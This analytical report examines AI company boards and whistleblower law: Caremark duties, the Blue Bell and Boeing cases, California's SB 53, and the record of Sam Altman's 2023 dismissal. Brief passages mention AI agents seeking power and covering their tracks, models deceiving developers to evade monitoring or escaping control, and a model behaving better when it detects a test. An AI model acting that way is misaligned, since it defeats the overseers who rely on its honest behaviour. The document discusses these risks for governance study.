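On 9 September 2026, the day Coxon announced his resignation, Paul Christiano explained in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) why he was joining the OpenAI nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee. He shared much of the sceptics' diagnosis, judging that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates.

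He gave two reasons for thinking the danger was close. Companies may soon automate AI research, so that each improvement speeds up the next. They also train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and cover their tracks.

His case for joining is that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". A leading developer can strengthen its safeguards, slow down where necessary and share evidence about risks without waiting for others, although he believes governments would also have to coordinate. He hoped to bring expertise to the committee, and was encouraged that its other members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership took these issues seriously. He said that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.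 By that standard, his appointment alone does not show that the committee works.

Christiano evidently rejects the strong claim, since otherwise there would be little point in joining. He is closer to accepting the weak one. In a November interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough to notice things going wrong and respond properly. He was speaking as a private citizen, and by then put the risk of an AI takeover within a year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

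According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he also thinks developers should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft. Fixing the security could take six to 12 months, and he admitted that few people share his view. So even a director with his expertise may recognise a danger and still have to persuade everyone else. But an OpenAI employee can now write to a committee with at least two members, Christiano and Kolter, who could probably follow a technical report without asking management to explain it.

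## The case for company bodies backed by law and outside recipients

Some people accept much of the sceptics' case but would still keep the boards, committees and trusts. They want the law to make directors listen, and they want employees to be able to go safely to a public authority if the directors do nothing. Devine, the whistleblowers' lawyer, took roughly this position before the Canadian parliamentarians.

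One argument for backing company bodies with law is that many employees already report to their company first. In 75 percent of successful whistleblower cases at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, the employee had gone to the company first, according to 2021 figures that AIWI cites. AIWI adds that 95 percent of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally. A high share would be expected, because a company can't easily punish someone for a report it never hears about, and the figure doesn't show how often internal reports lead to retaliation. Still, the figures suggest that a law protecting only reports to the government would miss most of the people who need it.

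Delaware's corporate law makes directors responsible for finding out about serious problems, and whistleblower laws such as SB 53 protect the employees who know about them.

### What Delaware expects a board to find out

The directors' duty takes its name from *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case about a healthcare company. The judge approved a settlement and thought the directors had probably done nothing wrong, but he also said that a board must make a good-faith effort to see that the company has a system for bringing important information to the directors in time. Under a later decision, a board fails in this duty if it sets up no reporting system at all, or sets one up and then consciously ignores it. Even gross carelessness is not enough for liability.

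Stockholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. They usually have to show first that the board could not decide impartially whether to sue. An employee who owns no shares can't bring such a suit.

The leading case on safety is *Marchand v. Barnhill*, which concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. In 2015 the company recalled all its products after listeria, a dangerous bacterium, spread through its plants. Three people died. A stockholder sued, a lower court dismissed the case, and the Delaware Supreme Court revived it. The opinion by Strine (2019) describes a board that allegedly had no committee responsible for food safety, no regular time for discussing it, and no rule requiring management to pass on safety reports.

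Blue Bell's managers received five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014, none of which appears in the board's minutes for those years. In September 2014, however, an executive did tell the directors that a recent sanitation audit had gone well. Under the law, the board's dependence on executives for information was a possible failure by the directors themselves.

The directors answered that regulators inspected the plants and that management regularly discussed operations with the board. Strine replied that the duty would be worthless if such discussions satisfied it, because management probably touches on operations at every board meeting of every company. Blue Bell made a single product, so food safety was "mission critical" and the board had to at least try to set up a way of hearing about it. The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so it took the stockholder's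 allegations as true.

The opinion also shows how closely a Delaware court may examine a director's independence. One Blue Bell director had started as an assistant to the chief executive's father and risen to chief financial officer. The chief executive's family later led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after the director. The court doubted that he could decide impartially whether to sue the chief executive. A court might also doubt the independence of an AI company director who owes their career to its chief executive.

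### Boeing's two cases

Boeing's stockholders brought a similar claim after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. They alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for hearing about safety problems. Delaware's Court of Chancery let the claim against the directors proceed in September 2021, and the two sides settled that November. Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to reforms (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). It created a board committee on aerospace safety, required regular reports to it, promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separated the jobs of chair and chief executive.

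In January 2024 a panel flew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Stockholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case. This time management had told the directors a great deal. Safety came up at every board meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. The stockholders recited 95 pages of supposed warnings from reports the directors had received. Zurn found that these described general risks, problems management was already working on, or matters unrelated to the accident.

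One problem was that workers sometimes certified a manufacturing step incorrectly. In 2023, the board's audit committee received a report that these errors had stayed steady since 2021 and that management's efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn did not count this as a red flag, meaning a warning so clear that ignoring it implies bad faith. She reasoned that management was paying close attention and that its reports did not show that the board needed to act. She also set aside accounts of retaliation against whistleblowers, because the stockholders had not alleged that the board knew of them.

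The first case helped give Boeing a safety committee, which it had not had before, but the second shows that directors who receive plenty of reports are fairly safe from liability even if a problem persists. An employee's warning may never count against the board if it stops with a manager. It would be harder to dismiss as a general risk if it reached the directors, named a specific danger and the law it breaks, and asked them to act.

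These claims are also very hard to win. Delaware judges have called the theory behind them possibly the most difficult in corporate law. A suit against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025, 29 years after *Caremark*. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, it was perhaps the first such claim involving a public company's director to reach trial. The duty probably influences boards more through their lawyers' advice than through damages.

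*Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Matera, 2026) notes that a 2023 decision about McDonald's extended the duty of oversight to officers within their own areas of responsibility. An officer in charge of safety who knowingly buried a serious report might therefore be liable too, although a stockholder would still have to prove bad faith.

### Risks that no law forbids

Delaware's courts give directors no discretion to let the company break the law, but a great deal over which lawful business risks it takes. In the second Boeing case, Zurn classed monthly production targets as a business risk. She also quoted a 2022 decision in which the court said that no Delaware court had ever held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk, though it was possible to imagine an extreme case in which one would.

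This is a serious limit for AI, because a company may break no law by releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon. A board that heard an employee's warning and released the model anyway could say that it had weighed a business risk. The idea of a mission-critical risk might help the employee, since safety is arguably as central to a company that mainly sells AI models as it was to Blue Bell. But Delaware's courts have not clearly defined what is mission critical, according to *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* (Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics), and the examples it draws from the cases include breaches of existing law. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

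SB 53 may have made some AI risks a matter of legal compliance. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that skips a test it promised in that framework now violates California law, whereas before it would only have broken a voluntary commitment. If an employee reported the skipped test to the directors and they did nothing, stockholders would have a better argument that the board had ignored a red flag.

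However, the company writes the framework and can promise less in it. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls it a "watered-down version" of the company's older Preparedness Framework. The older document commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities in certain areas, and the group says the newer one omits this commitment. If so, an employee who saw OpenAI break the commitment might have no breach of the SB 53 framework to report.

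### What SB 53 makes a company do with a report

SB 53 also has rules on reports, which give special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, certain thefts of a model, loss of control that injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

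A covered employee may report a breach of the law's transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The danger doesn't have to be illegal. But the law defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

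- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must run an internal process through which covered employees can report these concerns anonymously. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken, and must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

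If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person, but the clause does not expressly forbid sharing it. The clause also applies only when the employee makes an accusation. If a researcher writes that a test is inadequate without blaming anyone, the clause gives the company no reason to keep the report from the executive who approved the test.

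The quarterly rule would have helped at Blue Bell, where two years of bad results never reached the board. It would do much less for a researcher with a concern about a model due out next week, because the directors might not see the report until almost three months after the release. The law also doesn't mention bodies above or beside the board. Anthropic's trustees are not directors of the company, so the rule doesn't require that they get the reports. At OpenAI, the SSC's chair should get the reports under the agreement with California's attorney general.

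SB 53 also protects covered employees who skip the internal process and go straight to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. De George would have had them exhaust the internal channels before going public. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect employees who tell a journalist, even if the danger is imminent.

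### Penalties and protection

The law makes it easier for an employee who suffers retaliation to win a lawsuit. The employee has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

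The penalties payable to the state are probably a weaker deterrent than the threat of a lawsuit by the employee. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation covers failures such as not publishing required documents, making false statements about risk, not reporting incidents and not following the company's own framework. Amendments had cut this maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The $1 million penalty does not cover the duty to run an internal process, which is in a different part of the law. For retaliation, the state can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so each fine is less than 0.002 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

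LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who made an anonymous report, especially if only a small group of employees can use the channel, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop them from trying. The law also lets employees use the internal process in good faith, but protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" to believe that the danger or breach is real. Three odd transcripts from a model might be enough for a good-faith report, but they probably wouldn't give reasonable cause to believe in a danger to more than 50 people. If the company identified and punished the researcher who reported them, SB 53 might offer no remedy.

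### Who falls outside

The extra protection for reports of lawful dangers depends on whether an employee's job makes them a "covered employee", and the scope of that term is not yet settled. It could include most people who work on safety or information security, or only a team that deals with catastrophic risk. An engineer elsewhere in the company who discovers a danger might learn which reading is right only in court.

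California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report illegal conduct, including breaches of SB 53. Legislators removed contractors from the bill when they amended it, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. This leaves an odd gap, since AI companies often hire contractors to attack models in search of weaknesses or to evaluate their safety.

| Who reports | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law | A breach of SB 53 |
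|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected |
| Other employee | Not protected by SB 53 | Protected by California's general law |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected, unless a court treats a long-term contractor as an employee |

The table follows LawAI's reading of the law and applies to employees whose contracts come under Californian law. The ban on retaliation covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only those with revenue above $500 million must run the internal process. In January 2026, LawAI could name only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both conditions. More companies have probably met them since.

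Laws elsewhere show that a legislature could go further. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects people who report a danger to public health or safety, even if it would seriously harm only one person. The European Union's whistleblower directive also protects whistleblowers' family members, which could matter in San Francisco, where both partners in a couple may work in AI. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomes SB 53's internal channel and its requirement that companies post notices of employees' rights, but finds the law's protections inadequate overall.

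### Would reporting become paperwork?

A company could follow all of these rules without changing its conduct. Suppose it lists 40 employee reports in a quarterly slide deck, each with a polite response from management. After the second Boeing decision, its directors would be in a fairly strong legal position whether or not the responses were any good. The law gives directors a stronger personal reason to receive reports than to act on them.

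Supporters of legal duties can point to how the Blue Bell and Boeing boards responded to crises. When Blue Bell's recall began, its directors did not hold a series of emergency meetings and left the response to management. A month later, as the recall grew, they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive. Boeing's safety committee met within a day of the 2024 accident and twice more in the following week, and planned for some members to join a factory inspection. Boeing's reporting system had not ensured that the bolts were reinstalled, but it had given the company a group of directors who knew what to ask.

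Company records are also useful to outsiders. The stockholder who sued Blue Bell first used his right to inspect the company's books, and the minutes he obtained suggested that nobody had told the board. If an AI company has to keep quarterly reports, a later investigator can see what its directors knew and when. From January 2027, California's attorney general must report each year, in anonymous and aggregated form, on the employee reports the office has reviewed. This should give the public its first official figures, although they won't include concerns that stayed inside the companies.

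### Would an outside recipient understand the report?

Officials may have much less expertise in AI models than the people they are supposed to oversee. LawAI thinks California's agencies still need to build that expertise, and that their powers are unclear. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The attorney general has no clear mandate to step in if nobody has broken the law, and LawAI found that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An employee could therefore make a protected report to an office that can't assess it or act on it.

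Many reports don't need a specialist. An ordinary investigator can check whether a company ran a test that its framework promised, or whether it sent an employee the monthly updates. The possibility of an outside report may also make directors take an internal one more seriously. Outside reporting works less well when a researcher thinks that the company followed its framework but that the framework tests for the wrong thing. Somebody then has to judge the science, and for now the people best able to do it mostly work for the companies. LawAI proposes giving the agencies access to specialists, which would take money and time but no new legal theory.

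### Would secrets leak?

Each new recipient increases the risk that dangerous details will leak. SB 53 addresses this partly by exempting employees' reports from California's public records law. The attorney general may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Employees can also leave out the dangerous details, as Delmas advises.

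The law gives weaker protection to the reporter's identity. The attorney general must keep the annual report from compromising an employee's confidentiality, but LawAI found no requirement that the outside channels be anonymous or confidential. An employee who avoids the company's hotline for fear that managers will guess who raised the concern therefore has no guarantee that the state will keep their identity secret either.

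## What OpenAI's board knew before it dismissed Sam Altman

In 2023, OpenAI's directors relied on what Sam Altman, the chief executive, told them, and on anyone else who chose to approach them. California had not yet passed SB 53, so the company did not have to send them a quarterly account of employees' concerns.

The record of what the board learned is unusually full because most of the people involved testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the company's charitable mission. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave a deposition (sworn testimony before a trial) on 1 October 2025. He, Altman and several former directors and executives testified before a jury in Oakland in May 2026.

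Witnesses under oath can still be mistaken or biased. Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer in 2023, now runs a rival company, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats in the dispute. Sutskever has also started another AI company, but when he gave his deposition he still held a stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. His financial interests could have biased him for or against OpenAI.

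### Six directors, three of them executives

By autumn 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. The outside directors were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who founded the question-and-answer website Quora. The board oversaw the for-profit company and could dismiss the chief executive. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she had thought the organisation was built to resist pressure from investors, but the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed.

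The outside directors made up half the board, so they needed at least one executive's vote to dismiss Altman. They also saw little of the company's daily work. Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at the offices about as often as the board met, and he believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time.

### ChatGPT and the Startup Fund

In May 2024, Toner said on The TED AI Show podcast that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and "in some cases" lied outright, Fortune reported. Her best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she said the directors learned about on Twitter.

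She repeated this under oath at the trial. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said in testimony quoted by Daily Journal. She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time of the launch, testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about hearing nothing beforehand. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) notes, but her account agrees with the one Toner gave two years earlier.

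Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, responded to Toner's podcast interview partly by saying that over 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). That shows staff supported Altman, but it has no bearing on whether the directors knew about ChatGPT. A better defence might be that OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview and management didn't expect it to matter much. Even so, the directors would have depended on management to guess which products were important, and management's guess about ChatGPT was badly wrong.

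Toner also said in the interview that Altman had not disclosed his involvement with the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a press summary, reports that board members were surprised to learn he personally owned the $175 million fund, and that Altman said he did not benefit from it. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about OpenAI's dealings with companies Altman had invested in. Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and stayed out of decisions where appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But McCauley testified that directors had worried Altman was not disclosing potential conflicts, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

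The fund was unrelated to model safety, but if the directors could not count on Altman to mention his own business interests, they had less reason to accept his word on technical matters they couldn't easily check.

### What Altman said about safety reviews

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, ran a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB), an internal panel that reviewed models and features before release. The DSB was not part of the board of directors. Toner testified that the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She said in her podcast interview that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes on several occasions.

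In one case, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the same meeting in their New Yorker investigation, the subject of Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), and reported that Toner found out by asking for the paperwork. The DSB had not approved a feature that let users fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) or one that turned it into a personal assistant.

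Farrow and Marantz also reported that, as McCauley left the meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* instead describes a test of GPT-4 in India, but also says the approval was missing. Altman may not have thought to mention the lapse because it was Microsoft that had skipped the review. The lapse caused no security crisis, but it was a failure of the company's main safety check, and the directors heard about it from an employee.

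The evidence is strongest for a 2023 episode involving GPT-4 Turbo, because Murati described it under oath. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need DSB review. She checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's. She then had the DSB review the model as a precaution. An OpenAI representative told Farrow and Marantz that the matter was "not a big deal".

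At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked an expert witness to assume a stronger version, in which Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. Murati's testimony contradicts that version, and the judge later reminded the jury that "lawyers' questions are not evidence", according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). Murati also said Altman gave the wrong information to her, not to the directors. The directors heard about it from Sutskever.

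### Altman's answers

Altman rejected the accusations in general terms. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Molo named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had accused him under oath of lying to or misleading people. Altman replied that he wasn't aware of what they had said but did not agree. He attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and said he doubted that a lack of candour was the board's full reason. WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports that he answered "I do not think so" when asked whether he had misled people he did business with.

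Altman also told the jury that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (MEXC's *Altman denies deception as Musk trial puts OpenAI’s future on the line* (2026)). His intentions matter much more to a judgement of his character than to whether the board had the information it needed. If he misspoke about the GPT-4 approvals because he was careless or busy, the directors were just as misinformed about which features had passed review. McCauley testified that the directors had little confidence that the information they received let them make informed decisions.

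### How the complaints reached the outside directors

Murati began by complaining to Altman himself. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that she apparently shared a document with him, dated 30 September 2022, in which she wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was creating chaos. She also asked him to raise his concerns with her directly so that she didn't hear them from others. Most company policies recommend starting with a direct complaint, but Murati testified that Altman went on making her job harder.

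Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had doubts about Altman for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He said in his deposition that he waited to press his case because he had not thought removing Altman was feasible. He came to think it was feasible after several directors left in quick succession and most of the remaining board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

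Toner testified that the events leading to the dismissal started when Sutskever contacted her to confide his concerns. The two had not spoken often. Sutskever admitted that he had once supported asking Toner to leave the board, after she published a paper in October 2023 that he considered close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had discussed her removal with Altman. McCauley testified that Altman had lied to another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner to go. If Toner had left that autumn, Sutskever would have had only two outside directors to turn to.

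After some discussions, the outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. One section heading referred to "subtle retaliation" after Murati gave Altman feedback. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and they probably included texts between Altman and Brockman. Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

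Farrow and Marantz reported that Sutskever and like-minded colleagues gathered about 70 pages of Slack messages and personnel documents. Some of the material was photographed with a phone, apparently so that company devices would not record the copying.

Although Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known AI researchers in the world, he sent his memo about Altman to the three outside directors as a disappearing email. He said he worried that it would leak. He left Altman out because he felt that, if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". One director who received the memos told Farrow and Marantz that Sutskever had been "terrified".

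Murati also spoke to the directors herself. Toner testified that the concerns Murati and Sutskever raised had materially advanced the board's own concerns. On 16 November 2023, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document ending Altman's employment, and the board announced his dismissal the next day.

### Evidence that few people had checked

Sutskever's evidence was weaker than its length suggested. Under questioning, he said he had not asked Kwon about the DSB episode, although Kwon could have confirmed or denied it. The memo also contained an allegation about Altman's previous job that Murati had heard from another executive and passed on to Sutskever, who never asked that executive about it. He also did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had been present at meetings between Murati and Altman. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had fully believed what Murati told him.

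The memo listed several people the directors might want to interview. Sutskever did not know whether they had done so. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that secondhand knowledge should prompt further investigation. He also said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters.

Murati's testimony later supported the memo, at least on the DSB. But Sutskever could not have known this first-hand in 2023, and he admitted that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed the review. Murati supplied most of the evidence, which helped to bring about Altman's dismissal, but she testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive.

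Some of these gaps exist because the directors kept their discussions secret. Questions to other executives might have alerted Altman, and Sutskever expected him to shut down the discussions if he found out. It would have been hard for the directors to keep the discussions secret and also get Altman's side before they decided.

Toner's request for the DSB's paperwork shows a way around part of this problem. She checked a specific statement against a document, and had no source she might reveal by doing so. An employee who brings a concern to a director can make the same kind of check possible by giving the date of a review, the title of the document that records it, and the name of someone other than the accused who attended. A director can discreetly investigate a claim that the safety panel approved one of three particular features much more easily than a claim that the chief executive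 misleads people about safety.

### The reported letter from researchers

Less than a week after the dismissal, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the board about an AI breakthrough before Altman's removal. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress who later questioned OpenAI about safety, cited the story in a letter to Altman. If the report is right, technical staff wrote to the directors about a possible danger, which is the kind of concern a safety-minded board exists to receive.

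Reuters relied on unnamed sources and had not seen the letter. The Verge soon reported a denial from another unnamed source, who said that the board never received such a letter and that the company's research progress played no part in the dismissal.

In the sworn accounts, the letter plays no part in the dismissal. Toner said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. She traced the decision back to an approach from Sutskever. In his deposition, Sutskever explained at length who had asked for his memo and where its contents came from. The memo was about how Altman treated colleagues and what he told them.

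It is therefore fairly well established that a warning about a breakthrough did not drive the dismissal, but it is unclear whether researchers wrote to the board at all. They might have written a letter that never reached the directors, which would reflect worse on the board than if they had written nothing. Or the directors might have read a letter and not thought it important. Without the document or a named author, the story is poor evidence about whether researchers could get a warning to the board.

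### Could an ordinary researcher have done the same?

OpenAI's board was poorly informed when it relied on the chief executive, and considerably better informed when other people approached it. But the people who told it the most had advantages that few employees share. Sutskever sat on the board and could talk to the outside directors without an introduction. Murati worked with Altman every day and had copies of his messages. A researcher two or three levels down would probably have had neither the contacts nor the documents, and would have been easier to replace.

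Some employees did reach the directors. The employee who asked McCauley about India told her something important with one question, and she could follow it up without relying on the employee's judgement. Farrow and Marantz also reported that Jan Leike, who led work on AI alignment, emailed board members after the release of GPT-4. He wrote that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission" and that it put product and revenue first, then more capable models, then alignment and safety. McCauley emailed her fellow directors that the board should be increasing its scrutiny.

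So an employee could get a message to a director, and at least one director took such messages seriously. But Leike was a senior figure, and the employee who mentioned India had to catch McCauley as she left a meeting. A researcher who worked in another building that day, or who didn't know which directors were sympathetic, would have had a much poorer chance of getting a message through. The directors also couldn't easily make up for missed messages with their own knowledge of the products. One outside tester of GPT-4 noticed that the board didn't know about the model's jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past its safeguards, and hadn't tried the model before its early release.

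Informal contact also gave the directors a skewed view of what employees thought, because they heard mostly from people who were unhappy with Altman and confident enough to tell a director. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal, but within days most of them had threatened to leave. A board that regularly heard from a wider range of staff might have made the same decision, but it would have had a better idea of how employees would react.

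### A complaint about candour more than AI risk

Murati told the court that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". Many of the memo's examples fit this description, such as the claim that Altman told Sutskever and another researcher conflicting things about how he would run the company. Semafor quotes Farrow and Marantz as calling the material "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Leike's email was about safety priorities, but neither it nor the memo seems to have included a warning to the directors that a particular model was about to cause harm.

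The complaints about candour bear on AI risk in the case of the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", meaning that there is no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe. Directors therefore can't judge safety from a test score, and they need an honest account of what the reviewers examined, approved and turned down. If the chief executive gets that account wrong, the board may approve something that its own safety panel has not.

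David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, made a similar point. He assumed that Altman had released a model without review and falsely told colleagues it needed none, and said the board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. The assumption was probably false, given Murati's testimony, but the principle is sound, because directors who object to a skipped review only after harm occurs have given up their main way of preventing it.

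Directors need less expertise to dismiss a chief executive for a lack of candour than to act on a technical warning. Toner needed no training in machine learning to see that the DSB had approved one feature rather than three. She would have found it much harder to judge a researcher's evidence that a model behaved better when it detected a test.

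## Why the board's decision was reversed within five days

The best-known test of an AI company board's authority came when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They had the legal power to do so, and the law firm WilmerHale agreed when it later reviewed the episode for the company. But Altman was back in the job within five days.

### The five days

On the evening of Thursday 16 November 2023, the directors told Mira Murati that she would become interim chief executive the next day. GeekWire, drawing on exhibits from Elon Musk's lawsuit, reports that Murati phoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman of their decision.

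OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's dismissal on Friday 17 November. The directors wrote that they had carried out "a deliberative review process" and that his lack of candour had hindered the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities". They gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman, the president, as chair of the board, but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a few other researchers.

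By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers to create a new subsidiary for Altman to join, and were ready to file them on Monday morning. Meanwhile, Murati moved to rehire Altman, according to Fortune (2023). On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming company Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft (Nadella, 2023, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*).

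On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. About 500 people signed at first, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 staff, or 97 percent, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s* (2023). Murati signed, and so did Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal.

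The other three directors had still not given way on Tuesday morning. Shear was talking to them while Altman texted Microsoft's executives about possible new directors. By evening Altman had proposed a board of three: Bret Taylor, a technology executive; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and Adam D'Angelo, the only old director to stay. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat. OpenAI announced the deal late on 21 November in California, which was already 22 November on the east coast.

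### The directors' silence

The staff who signed the letter said the board never gave evidence for its accusations against Altman, Fortune reported. Nadella testified in May 2026 that he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement, according to GeekWire. Altman told the same jury that the directors had given him little justification either, Quartz reported.

Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* concluded that the directors' "silence doomed them". Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, testified that the board heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup" (Piedmont Exedra). Employees who had heard this and read only the board's short announcement had little reason to side with the directors.

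WilmerHale found that the board's statement accurately described its decision and reasons. But the statement gave too little detail to be persuasive. The directors may have had a good reason to hold back, because publishing screenshots of Murati's messages would probably have exposed her as a source while she was running the company.

A board that acts on an employee's concern could face the same choice. It may need to show its evidence to win over the staff, but doing so may reveal who provided it.

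### Little preparation for the reaction

WilmerHale found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman answer its concerns. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease problems among the managers and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. They had no permanent successor ready and appointed two interim chief executives in three days, and Nadella called their handling of the dismissal "amateur city".

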